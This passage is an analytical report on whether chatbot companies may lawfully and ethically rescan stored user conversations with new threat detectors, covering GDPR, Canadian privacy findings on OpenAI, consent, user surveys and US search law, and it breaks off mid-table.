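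A leak also does more harm when the archive is larger. If traffic is constant, a company that keeps chats for five years exposes about 60 times as many in a breach as one that keeps them for 30 days. People inside an organisation can misuse old records too. In August 2026 the surveillance firm Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days after dozens of cases of abuse by police, The Next Web reports.

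A company could compromise by keeping unflagged chats longer if their scores were near the threshold. If it kept everything above 0.25 for six months and let no person read it, the man's chat at 0.31 would still be there in September even if he had deleted it in April. The worst misses, which scored near zero, would still be deleted. The company would also have to tell users that a chat they delete might remain stored for six months, even if no detector had flagged it. A small random sample, stored briefly and separated from users' names, would give the company less chance of stopping an attack but would measure its old detector more fairly, at least for common kinds of misuse.

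### When a court overrides deletion

On 13 May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for its copyright suit. Someone who deleted a chat on 20 April could have expected it to be gone by 20 May. The order kept that chat in storage for at least four more months, because OpenAI's duty to preserve new data lasted until 26 September.

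The order left OpenAI with months of text that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that it stored this data separately, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it could use the data only to meet legal obligations. Running a new detector over the data for safety work would have broken that commitment.

In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. The 2025 preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had never stored their text. The newer designs do keep that text, in the customer's own storage, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained by August whether a court could demand it in a suit against the AI company, according to *Comparing OpenAI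 and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

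## Using old conversations for a new purpose under data protection law

A company can store chats lawfully and still break the law by running a new detector over them, because the GDPR regulates each use of personal data as well as its storage. Suppose a small chatbot company in Belgium holds 40 million chats from the past two years. In September it gets a detector that recognises planned violence better than its old one, and it wants to use it to scan all the chats. One of them is from the man who asked in March about his town's fair.

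Chats linked to an account are personal data, and an automatic scan is "processing" under the GDPR even if no person reads the results. The company therefore has to justify scanning all 40 million chats, including those no reviewer will open.

### Was safety scanning a purpose from the start?

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. The first thing to check is the privacy notice that was in force when each person wrote, since a later revision doesn't change what the company told them at the time.

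OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, is an example of such a notice. The purposes it lists include preventing illegal activity and misuse of the services, "including by monitoring any Content submitted", and preventing harm to users or other people. The policy doesn't mention rescanning stored chats with later detectors, but it doesn't limit the monitoring to new messages.

If the Belgian company used similar wording two years ago, it can argue that the purpose is the same and only the tool has changed, as when an email provider updates its spam filter. The argument's weakness is that the wording could cover so much. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that a phrase such as "IT-security purposes" is usually too vague without more detail. "Preventing misuse" is not much more precise, and if it covered every future detector,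 purpose limitation would hardly restrict rescans.

Whether a rescan serves a new purpose depends largely on the threat it looks for. A company that has always looked for violent threats and now looks for violent plans is probably pursuing the same purpose. This is harder to argue for a detector that looks for tax fraud, or for signs that a user has become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. If the privacy notice said only that the company used chats to answer questions and improve its models, any scan for violence is a new purpose.

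### The compatibility test, factor by factor

Article 6(4) allows a new purpose if the user consents or a suitable law provides for it. Otherwise the company has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and the article lists five factors to consider.

The company must consider how the new purpose is linked to the original one. In its judgment on Digi's test database, the Court of Justice asked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link. It thought that fixing faults could meet this standard, because customers expect a provider to do so. Keeping a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack is fairly close to the purpose of running the chatbot, while supplying the police with suspects is much further from it.

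The context in which the company collected the conversations also matters, especially its relationship with its users. Many people write to a chatbot as they would in a diary. A company that has always warned users about monitoring has a much stronger case for rescanning old conversations than one that hasn't.

The nature of the data weighs against the scan, since 40 million chats will include details of people's illnesses, religious doubts and sex lives. The possible consequences differ widely between users. For almost everyone, software processes the chat and nothing else happens, but a stranger will read a few people's chats, and some of those people may lose an account or be visited by the police.

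Safeguards are the one factor the company can still change. The article gives encryption and *pseudonymisation* as examples. Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Reviewers could then read the man's questions without seeing his name, and the company would look it up only if two reviewers agreed that he seemed dangerous.

No court appears to have applied these factors to a chat rescan. A scan for grave violence, run with names hidden, would probably pass if the company had at least told users that it monitored for misuse. The scan would probably fail if the company had promised to use chats only to answer questions.

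### Legitimate interests in three steps

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6(1), but lawyers disagree about whether a compatible new use needs a separate one. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, suggests that the basis for the original collection is enough. The regulators' 2013 opinion, written under an older law, treated compatibility and legal basis as separate requirements. The original basis for storing a chat is usually the contract with the user, but answering the user's questions doesn't require searching old chats for attackers. A careful company would therefore look for a separate basis, most likely *legitimate interests* under Article 6(1)(f).

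The company must first name a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's. OpenAI's policy refers to its own interests and those of third parties and "broader society" in protecting people's rights, safety and property. A 2023 judgment makes it less certain that these interests are sufficient. In a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police prevent and detect crime, because this is unrelated to its commercial activity.

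Recital 50 seems to support the opposite view, since it treats reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases as a legitimate interest. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish between reporting a danger the company has come across and searching everyone's data for dangers. On that reading, the Belgian company should define its interest as preventing people from using its service to plan attacks. But the definition has to match what the company does. If it only calls the police after a match and never closes an account, a regulator may not believe that protecting the service is its interest.

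The next step is to show that the scan is necessary for that interest, which means that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The company could start with accounts that its old detector had already flagged, or scan only the last 90 days of chats, about 5 million. To justify scanning the other 35 million, it would need evidence that people often write about attacks more than three months ahead.

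Finally, the company has to balance its interest against users' rights and reasonable expectations, with particular care for children. At the rates in the earlier example of a billion chats, reviewers would read about 40 harmless chats to find three dangerous ones, which might well be proportionate. With the weaker detector from that example, they would read 4,000, which would be much harder to defend. A company can't do this balancing properly if it hasn't measured its false-positive rate.

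### Why legal obligation and vital interests rarely fit

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a company to process data when a law requires it to, but no EU law requires chatbot companies to search old chats for planned violence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report a suspected threat to life when they become aware of one. It is debatable whether this duty covers chatbots, and even if it does, it doesn't require companies to search for threats.

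Article 6(1)(d) allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life. In the Meta judgment, the court held that a commercial social network can't rely on this basis in the abstract to justify processing everyone's data preventively. The basis fits better once the company has found a specific danger. OpenAI's policy gives the example of a safety alert about a teenager. The Belgian company could therefore use legitimate interests for the scan and vital interests for an urgent warning about one person.

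### Health, religion and suspected crimes

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but most users won't have given it for a rescan. Another exception allows processing for a substantial public interest, but only on the basis of a law. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person can't give consent, for example because they are unconscious.

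The man's questions about gates and ambulances aren't sensitive, but other conversations in the archive are. In the Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Taken literally, this would make it very hard to scan any large collection of private chats without explicit consent. It would also put live monitoring in legal doubt, because that detector processes the same sensitive words.

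Britain's data protection authority, which applies a similar law, takes a less strict view. It considers how certain an inference about someone's health or beliefs is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. Under that approach, a detector that looks for plans to attack a crowd might process a chat about depression without using it as health data. That argument fails if the detector treats signs of psychosis as a warning of violence, because the detector is then using health data. Of the rules in this area, Article 9 probably poses the greatest legal risk to a scan of the whole archive.

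Article 10 covers data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or under the control of an official authority. It can be hard to tell when a suspicion counts as data about an offence. British law explicitly includes allegations, while elsewhere in Europe the answer depends partly on national law. A score of 0.86 on the man's chat probably doesn't count, because asking about a fair is not a crime. A reviewer's note that he "appears to be preparing an attack" is much more likely to count. Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to record what a person wrote separately from what reviewers suspect.

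### Notice, objections and automated decisions

If the purpose is new, Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires the company to tell users about it before the scan starts. A general notice to all users is enough, so the company doesn't have to warn a particular user that it suspects him, but the article has no exception for inconvenience. Some dangerous users may delete their chats after reading the notice, which would make the archive an even worse record of what the old detector missed. The company also holds data about people its users mention, such as a colleague someone threatens. Article 14 covers these people, but it exempts the company from informing them if that would take disproportionate effort.

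Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons specific to their situation. A novelist, for example, might object that her drafts are full of murders. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It could probably do so for an account with a specific and serious flag. A general wish to scan everyone would be a weaker reason to override an objection from someone the company has no reason to suspect. But if every objection succeeded, attackers could also avoid scanning by objecting. OpenAI's policy lists this right but doesn't explain how the company would handle an objection to safety monitoring.

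Article 22 generally prohibits decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The only exceptions are explicit consent, a law that authorises the decision, or a contract that requires it. An automatic report to the police would almost certainly count as such a decision, and closing an account that holds years of someone's work might. Having a person approve each case helps only if that person really decides. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Reviewers who confirm 99% of flags after a few seconds each would give the Belgian company little protection.

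The company will almost certainly need an impact assessment under Article 35 before it starts the scan, because it plans to process sensitive data on a large scale. In the assessment, the company describes the scan, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to users and the measures against them. If the remaining risk is high, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead. It should also revisit the assessment whenever it changes the detector substantially, so that the description of the scan stays accurate.

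### Do the rules on private messages cover a chat with a machine?

The EU's ePrivacy rules are stricter than the GDPR. They normally stop providers from scanning private messages without consent, and the temporary exception for detecting child abuse wouldn't cover detecting planned attacks. If these rules applied to chatbots, the Belgian company's arguments about legitimate interests would be of little use.

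EU rules on interpersonal communications apply to services that let a finite number of people exchange messages with recipients they choose. Most one-to-one chatbot conversations are probably outside these rules, because a chatbot is not a person and the company that runs it takes part in the exchange instead of carrying a message to someone else. The preamble to the EU's telecoms code could support the opposite view, since it includes some communications with organisations when a natural person is involved on at least one side. That passage makes sense for an email to a bank, but it is hard to apply to a conversation in which nobody at the company reads the message.

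The answer changes when people use a chatbot service to write to each other. According to OpenAI's policy, some of its services let users message each other, and those messages count as "Content" along with everything else. A company that offers messaging should leave those messages out of a rescan until it knows which rules apply, unless messaging is only a minor feature tied to another service.

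### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed a package on 19 November 2025 that would amend the GDPR, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One new article, 88c, would cover legitimate interests in developing and operating AI. Since many new detectors are AI models, the article might help justify a rescan.

National governments were sceptical at first. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. In April the governments explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October includes a version of the article, numbered 88bis, according to the Council of the EU's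 *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Accounts of that version differ. *AI*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, warns that companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest in anything they do "in the context of AI", even with chats from decades ago. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes a narrower change: companies could train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, but Article 6 would remain the legal basis and people would have a right to object. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes "clarifications" to the legal basis for AI training data and new safeguards for using sensitive data. Noyb and Rudl also disagree about Germany, which noyb lists as a supporter but Rudl reports voted against. Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis would settle only the legal basis, so a company that had promised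 to use chats only to answer users would still have to deal with purpose limitation.

None of this is law yet. Parliament can't negotiate with the governments until it settles its own position, which Rudl expected to happen in February 2027. That date may slip. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that disagreements within the largest political group had paused Parliament's talks. For now, a company that rescans chats has to follow the current GDPR.

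### The Canadian test and the findings on OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, has no list of legal bases like the one in the GDPR. Section 5(3) allows a company to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Courts applying it have usually asked whether the company has a real need, whether the practice meets that need, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit is worth the loss of privacy. This test resembles the GDPR's test for legitimate interests, but passing it doesn't replace consent. PIPEDA also has no compatibility test, so a new purpose normally requires new consent unless an exception applies.

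In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published findings on how OpenAI had trained the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers the reuse of people's chats for training, not for safety scans, but both reuse text that people wrote for another reason.

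The four commissioners accepted that training on chats was an appropriate purpose. They thought it served a real need and that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk, partly because OpenAI used software to filter out personal details. However, the federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI should have obtained users' express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and many users probably didn't realise that their words might train a model or that human trainers might read them. Quebec's commission added that the default setting should have kept chats out of training.

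A rescan for planned violence would probably pass the purpose test more easily, since preventing an attack is a stronger reason than improving a chatbot's answers. It might do worse on proportionality, because the filter that helped OpenAI's case removes names, and a company that wants to stop an attacker eventually needs the attacker's name. The findings on consent apply almost directly, because a rescan can also expose sensitive chats to people the user never expected to read them. The federal commissioner noted, however, that users' expectations had changed since ChatGPT's launch as they learned more about AI. A company could argue that users now expect safety scans too, although that argument is weaker for chats from several years ago.

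The commissioners also found that OpenAI had released the models without a finished retention policy. The company kept data collected from the web for "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models. A company that keeps chats until it has a new detector could be criticized for the same reason. OpenAI has since adopted formal retention schedules, and it promised to confirm within six months that old datasets kept only as a scientific record would not be used again in active model development. A company that keeps old chats to measure its detectors could similarly prevent those chats from being used for enforcement.

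OpenAI disputed most of the findings but agreed to further changes. The federal commissioner considered the case conditionally resolved. His counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta did not, because OpenAI had no consent for data it had taken from the web, and Quebec's commission left consent and retention unresolved. Scassa, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, attributes the split to differences in wording between laws that are supposed to be substantially similar. The federal and British Columbia commissioners could therefore reach different conclusions about the same rescan. The federal commissioner can only make non-binding recommendations, while the provincial ones can issue orders (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026).

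### Four ways to design the rescan

The Belgian company could avoid some of these problems by scanning less or by doing less with the results. The GDPR presumes that statistical use is compatible with the original purpose if the company has suitable safeguards, but the company may not then use the results to make decisions about individuals.

The verdicts in the table are for a company whose old notice mentioned monitoring for misuse but not rescans. They are estimates, because no regulator appears to have ruled on any of these designs.

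| Design | Purpose under the GDPR | Legitimate interests | Main remaining problem | Likely result under the GDPR | Likely result under PIPEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases only | Probably the original one | Strong, since few people are affected and suspicion already exists | Article 10, because the files may record suspected offences | Probably lawful | Appropriate purpose, with the best case for existing consent |
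| Random sample, names hidden | Checking the old detector, which is closely linked to safety | Fairly strong if the sample is small | Article 9, and deciding in advance what to do about a dangerous chat | Probably lawful for measurement | Probably an appropriate purpose, but consent is uncertain |
| All chats | The original one only if the notice was specific enough | Uncertain, depending on false alarms and the age of the chats | Article 9, across the whole archive | Open to serious challenge | Possibly an appropriate purpose, but express consent is probably needed |
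| Statistics only | Presumed compatible, with safeguards | Strong | Article 9, and the company can't act on what it finds | Probably lawful | Appropriate purpose, but consent may still be needed |

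## Whether users have consented

A company that doesn't want to argue about legitimate interests may make the simpler argument that its users agreed to the rescanning.

1. Users accepted terms that let the company scan chats for safety.
2. A rescan is a safety scan.
3. Therefore users have consented to rescans.

The man who asked a chatbot about his town's fair presumably accepted such terms before he typed anything. The argument succeeds only if both premises are true and "consent" means the same thing throughout, and there are problems with all three conditions.

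### What users accepted

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) collected 27 public documents from six US companies for *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, and the terms in them are broad. Anthropic reserves the right, "at our sole discretion, to report information from or about you" to law enforcement. Meta tells users of its AI that its review of their chats "may be automated or manual (human)". These terms, like the monitoring clause in OpenAI's European policy, are not limited to new messages, so a lawyer could argue that they also cover older chats.

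It is harder to know what the terms permit. OpenAI's safety notice describes referrals for imminent risks to other people, but its US privacy policy also allows sharing with governments to protect the company's property, and OpenAI doesn't state which document prevails. Three of the researchers studied the companies' documents closely and each assessed the same 48 points using shared guidelines, but they still disagreed on seven. An ordinary user who skimmed the terms once is unlikely to understand them better.

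Most people seem to know much less. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 US adults in June 2026 about six facts, including that employees can review chats and that settings for deleting them vary between companies. It found that 43% knew none of the six, as did about a third of active AI users. DuckDuckGo sells access to a private chatbot, and PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* points out that the questions came from an interested party. Even so, the figures would have to be badly wrong before a company could assume that nearly all its users knew these facts.

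Users also had little chance to refuse. Anthropic let people opt out of model training in 2025, but the opt-out did not stop it from processing chats flagged for safety review, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). OpenAI asks European users for consent before it uses their past chats to personalise advertising, but not before it monitors chats for safety. This difference makes sense because people planning attacks would refuse. But if users cannot refuse a scan, the company has to justify it on grounds other than consent.

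### Old terms and new detectors

A user who accepted one method of searching may not have accepted another, even if the new detector serves the same purpose as the old one. An airline passenger who agrees to have her bag screened can't complain when the airport buys a better X-ray machine, but she could if the new machine also read the letters in her bag. Likewise, a user might accept a detector that scores single messages and object to one that infers an intention from several ordinary questions. The man had no way to consider the second kind in March.

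Some companies told users that detection would improve. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said the company might use flagged chats to "improve our ability to detect and enforce our Usage Policy". That helps justify using flagged chats to build a new detector, but not rescanning the man's chat, which nobody had flagged. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), a running summary of revisions, shows that terms also change, so users from different years have accepted different terms.

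Medical researchers face a similar problem when people donate tissue for studies not yet designed. One solution is *broad consent*, in which donors approve a described category of future research, usually with ethics committee oversight and a right to withdraw. By analogy, a user who agreed to scans for plans to hurt people has arguably agreed to scans for plans involving a weapon invented later, but not to scans for emotional dependence.

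Consent is hardest to judge when the law changes after a conversation. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in 2025 how to order a medicine, and her state bans it in 2026. A new detector for illegal purchases might flag her conversation. She accepted scans for crimes, but she had no reason to think her question could ever count as one.

### Contract, legal basis and moral permission

A company can obtain contractual consent fairly easily, because US courts often enforce terms that people accepted with a click and never read. If those terms covered monitoring of stored chats, a user would probably struggle to win a breach of contract suit over a rescan.

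Under the GDPR, consent is a valid legal basis only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Accepting long terms to open an account doesn't meet that standard, and OpenAI relies on other legal bases for its safety monitoring in Europe. In Canada, where privacy law depends more heavily on consent, the findings on OpenAI's training suggest that broad terms may not be enough for sensitive chats.

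Consent can also mean moral permission, which makes an act acceptable that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient allows a surgeon to operate. To give it, the person has to understand roughly what will happen and be able to say no. The consent argument is most persuasive when its proponents switch from the contract to moral permission without mentioning the change. The man's click may protect the company in court, but it is poor evidence that he thought a stranger could read his questions six months later.

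### The Federal Trade Commission on changed promises

A company might try to fix weak terms by adding a clause about rescans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned against a similar step in *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024). In the agency's view, a company that loosens its limits on using people's data may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it discloses the change only by a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The FTC's examples were sharing data with third parties and using it to train AI. In its 2012 privacy report, the agency had already asked companies to get affirmative express consent before using data in a materially different way from what they had claimed when collecting it. Users must actively agree to give this consent, so continuing to use the service isn't enough.

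The FTC's position goes back to a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes the case. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' details without their explicit consent. It rented them to marketers anyway, then changed its policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of making information public that users had set to private. In 2023 it accused the genetic testing company Vitagene of expanding, without customers' consent, the list of businesses that might receive their data, including data it had already collected.

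All three companies settled, so the cases show what the FTC will pursue but not what a court would decide. The cases also involved commercial uses. A practice is unfair under US law only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company that rescanned chats to prevent a killing would have a better argument that the benefits outweigh the harm than one that rented out addresses. If its old policy already allowed monitoring, it might not have broken a promise. The FTC's position matters most for a company that once promised that it would use chats only to answer questions, or that only software would read them.

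Companies can choose to leave old data under old terms. When Anthropic extended storage to five years for users who allowed training, it applied the new period only to "new or resumed chats", according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. A company could similarly announce today that it will run future detectors over chats written from now on. Users would then have much better notice that those chats might be rescanned, although the man's chat from last March would be off limits.

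### A confession typed at night

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a different account of privacy called *contextual integrity*. She argues that people share information in particular settings, each with its own norms about where the information may go. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. In her view, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, whether or not the person signed a consent form.

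Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she sometimes imagines pushing her brother down the stairs. She adds that he hurt her when they were children and that she has never told anyone. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five elements, and changing any one of them creates a new flow that may need a new justification.

| Element | When she writes | When the company rescans | If the company calls the police |
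|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The company | The company |
| Recipient | The chatbot | A detector, then perhaps a reviewer | The police |
| People described | The woman and her brother | The same | The same |
| Type of information | A confession | A confession with a danger score | A report about a suspect |
| Condition | To answer her that night | To look for danger months later | To prevent harm, and perhaps to prosecute |

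On this account, her acceptance of the terms matters but doesn't settle whether she consented to the rescan. A rescan changes who receives her words and why. The delay also matters, because she wrote to get through one night, not to create a record of her state of mind for later use.

The theory is hard to apply because chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Cheon and colleagues therefore propose their own baseline, under which a company uses chats only to answer the user and has to justify any other use. They acknowledge that they chose this baseline and did not observe it among users. They accept detection and human review for safety if the company discloses their scope and standards, but set stricter conditions for sending a chat to the police. By that standard, a company could rescan the woman's confession if it had told her that it rescans stored chats, but there would still have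 to be a serious, usually imminent, threat before it called the police.

Users and chatbot companies can have very different expectations about who will read a conversation. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman on a written-threats charge after Anthropic reported messages to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office with a gun. She said she had used Claude as a diary, which is normally private, but the company had a monitoring system and staff who reviewed its alerts.

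### What users expect

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated their agreement that their chats would stay private at an average of 40 on a 100-point scale. So users doubt that their chats will stay private, but that doesn't mean they know about rescans.

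The researchers also asked each person to rate, out of 100, the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, with the recipient, purpose and safeguards chosen at random. Scenarios scored about 4 points lower when the user wasn't told about the collection than when the user consented. Telling users without asking them scored about the same as asking. The survey didn't detect a higher score for fighting terrorism than for improving the product. The statistical model's reference scenario had an estimated score of only 41, even though it included consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details.

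Canadians sound much more willing when asked about reporting a particular user. The Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports a survey of 4,005 adults taken a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In it, 32% wanted companies to be legally required to report even potentially illegal activity, 45% wanted this only for illegal activity, and 9% wanted no requirement. Among women over 54, 46% chose the broadest requirement, compared with 17% of men under 35. The Logic (2026) surveyed its subscribers, who aren't a representative sample, and found that 77% supported mandatory reporting of suspected imminent violence. Nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy.

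These results don't necessarily conflict. The US scenarios described handing over a person's conversations, sometimes all of them, with no sign that the person was dangerous. The Canadian questions were about a user who had already written something alarming. A rescan involves both situations, because the company has to search everyone's chats to find the alarming ones, but neither survey asked about that search.

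### Whether any norm protects a plan to kill

A defender of rescans can reply that no reasonable norm protects a plan to kill. Even therapists, who have a strong duty of confidentiality, may break it over a serious threat. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. If a reviewer finds a real plan in an old chat, the lack of consent is not a good reason to stay silent.

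That reply settles what to do about a real plan, but the company doesn't know which chats contain one until it has searched them all. In the earlier example of a billion chats, reviewers opened about 1,000 harmless conversations to find 81 dangerous ones, and the norm at issue protects the users who had the harmless ones.

The comparison with therapists is also weaker than it looks. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that therapists know about their patients' lives and possible access to weapons, while AI companies mostly have fragments of text. Unlike a therapist, a reviewer with only the woman's confession would not know whether she had ever hurt her brother.

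The defender could answer that users would accept the risk if they thought about it, as they do when they go to fairs. At the rates in that example, a harmless chat has about one chance in a million of reaching a reviewer, so someone with a thousand stored chats has about one chance in a thousand of having any of them reviewed. Many people might accept that risk. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. It is a better argument than pointing to the terms, because it depends on how well the rescan works. But novelists and people in a crisis are far more likely to have a chat flagged than someone who asks for recipes.

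### Whether monitoring changes what people write

The best-known studies of how surveillance affects what people read and search for followed Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 of mass surveillance by the US government. Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data from 11 countries and found fewer searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies compared periods before and after the news, so other events could explain part of the change. A government can also do more to a person than a chatbot company can.

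Recent evidence about chatbots is more limited. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), people who shared an account said they avoided topics or toned down messages before sending them. They were worried about friends and relatives, who may deter people more than an unknown reviewer would. The ten students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) paid little attention to privacy until the researchers added a privacy panel to the chatbot, after which they did more to protect sensitive details. Ten students are too few to estimate the size of this effect, and nobody appears to have measured what people stop asking after a company announces a rescan.

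If the effect is real, some of the people who censor themselves will be those who most need to talk. The woman might never have mentioned her brother. Self-censorship is also the only form of refusal available to every user, and it can't protect messages they wrote before a rescan. The woman can share less in future conversations, but her only option for what she has already confessed is to delete it.

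### Deleted chats, children, third persons and employees

Deleting a chat is about the clearest way a user can withdraw permission. But companies often take up to 30 days to remove the text, so a rescan during that time could still find it. A company should exclude deleted chats from rescans unless it had already flagged them and its terms said it would keep flagged text. Some attackers would escape detection as a result, but searching text that users think is gone would make the delete button misleading. In 2021 the FTC acted against Everalbum, a photo app that had kept pictures from deactivated accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete the pictures and the models it had built with users' photos. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one participant wanted independent checks that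 companies delete conversations.

Children can't give the same permission as adults. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission, but a parent who approves homework help hasn't approved a search through a teenager's confessions, some of which may be about the parent. A chat someone wrote at 14 may also still be in storage when they are 19. By then, the parent's permission is an odd basis for rescanning it, and the user may have changed completely. A user's young age when they wrote a chat is a reason to be slower to treat it as a threat, but not a reason to ignore signs that a child is in danger.

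The woman's brother never agreed to any terms. Anthropic's terms have users "represent and warrant" that they hold all the permissions needed for the company to process what they submit. This clause may shift legal responsibility to the woman, but she never asked her brother, so it doesn't mean he consented. He might want the company to warn him if she is dangerous, but he might not want a reviewer to read an accusation that he can't answer.

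Employees often use chatbots through accounts that belong to their employer. OpenAI warns that administrators of a business account can access its content. As the customer, an employer can agree to a rescan, and it has a fair claim to check work documents, but its agreement isn't the employee's consent. European regulators think employees can rarely consent freely to what an employer wants, because they could lose their job for refusing. Someone who has left the company may be unable to log in and delete the personal chats they wrote there. If a rescan flags one of those chats, the AI company has to decide whether to tell the employer, who may have no need to know.

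## Government requests, search law and disclosure to police

Consent and privacy law limit what a company may do with its users' chats. If a government asked for the search, constitutional limits on state searches may also apply. Suppose a company rescans its archive on its own initiative, and a reviewer reads the chat from the man who asked about his town's fair and calls the police. The man would lose just as much privacy if the company had run the same rescan because the police asked it to. In the United States, though, the police request could make the rescan a government search, and a court might then exclude the chat from his trial.

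### When a private search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. The Supreme Court ruled in 1921 that the amendment does not bind private parties, so a company can search the records on its own servers without a warrant, although contracts and privacy statutes still apply.

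The exception is a private party that acts as an instrument or agent of the government. Several federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had its own reasons. The Supreme Court looks at all the circumstances. In *Skinner* (1989), it considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers, some of which allowed railways to test staff but didn't require it. The Court treated even the optional tests as the government's, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and claimed a share in the results. (It then upheld the tests as reasonable.)

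Courts have generally found that email and storage companies scan for child abuse images on their own behalf, because they want to keep such material off their services. The duty to report what they find doesn't change this, since US law doesn't require them to look. The same reasoning would probably apply if a company chose to rescan stored conversations for planned violence.

### Opening a file that no employee has seen

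Even after a private search, the police may need a warrant to look at the results. In *Jacobsen* (1984), staff at Federal Express opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder hidden in a tube, and called federal drug agents. An agent took the bags out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that he needed no warrant to reopen the parcel, because he was virtually certain to find nothing significant beyond what the staff had told him. He needed none for the chemical test either, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in that.

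Regional federal appeals courts disagree about how *Jacobsen* applies when only software has examined a file. In the five cases below, hash matching had linked a user's file to a known abuse image, and no employee had looked at the user's copy.

| Case | What happened | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | AOL's software matched one of four pictures attached to an email. An analyst at NCMEC opened the email and all four pictures. | NCMEC acted as the government or its agent, and it searched more than AOL had |
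| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Microsoft's software matched pictures in online storage, and a detective opened them. | No warrant needed |
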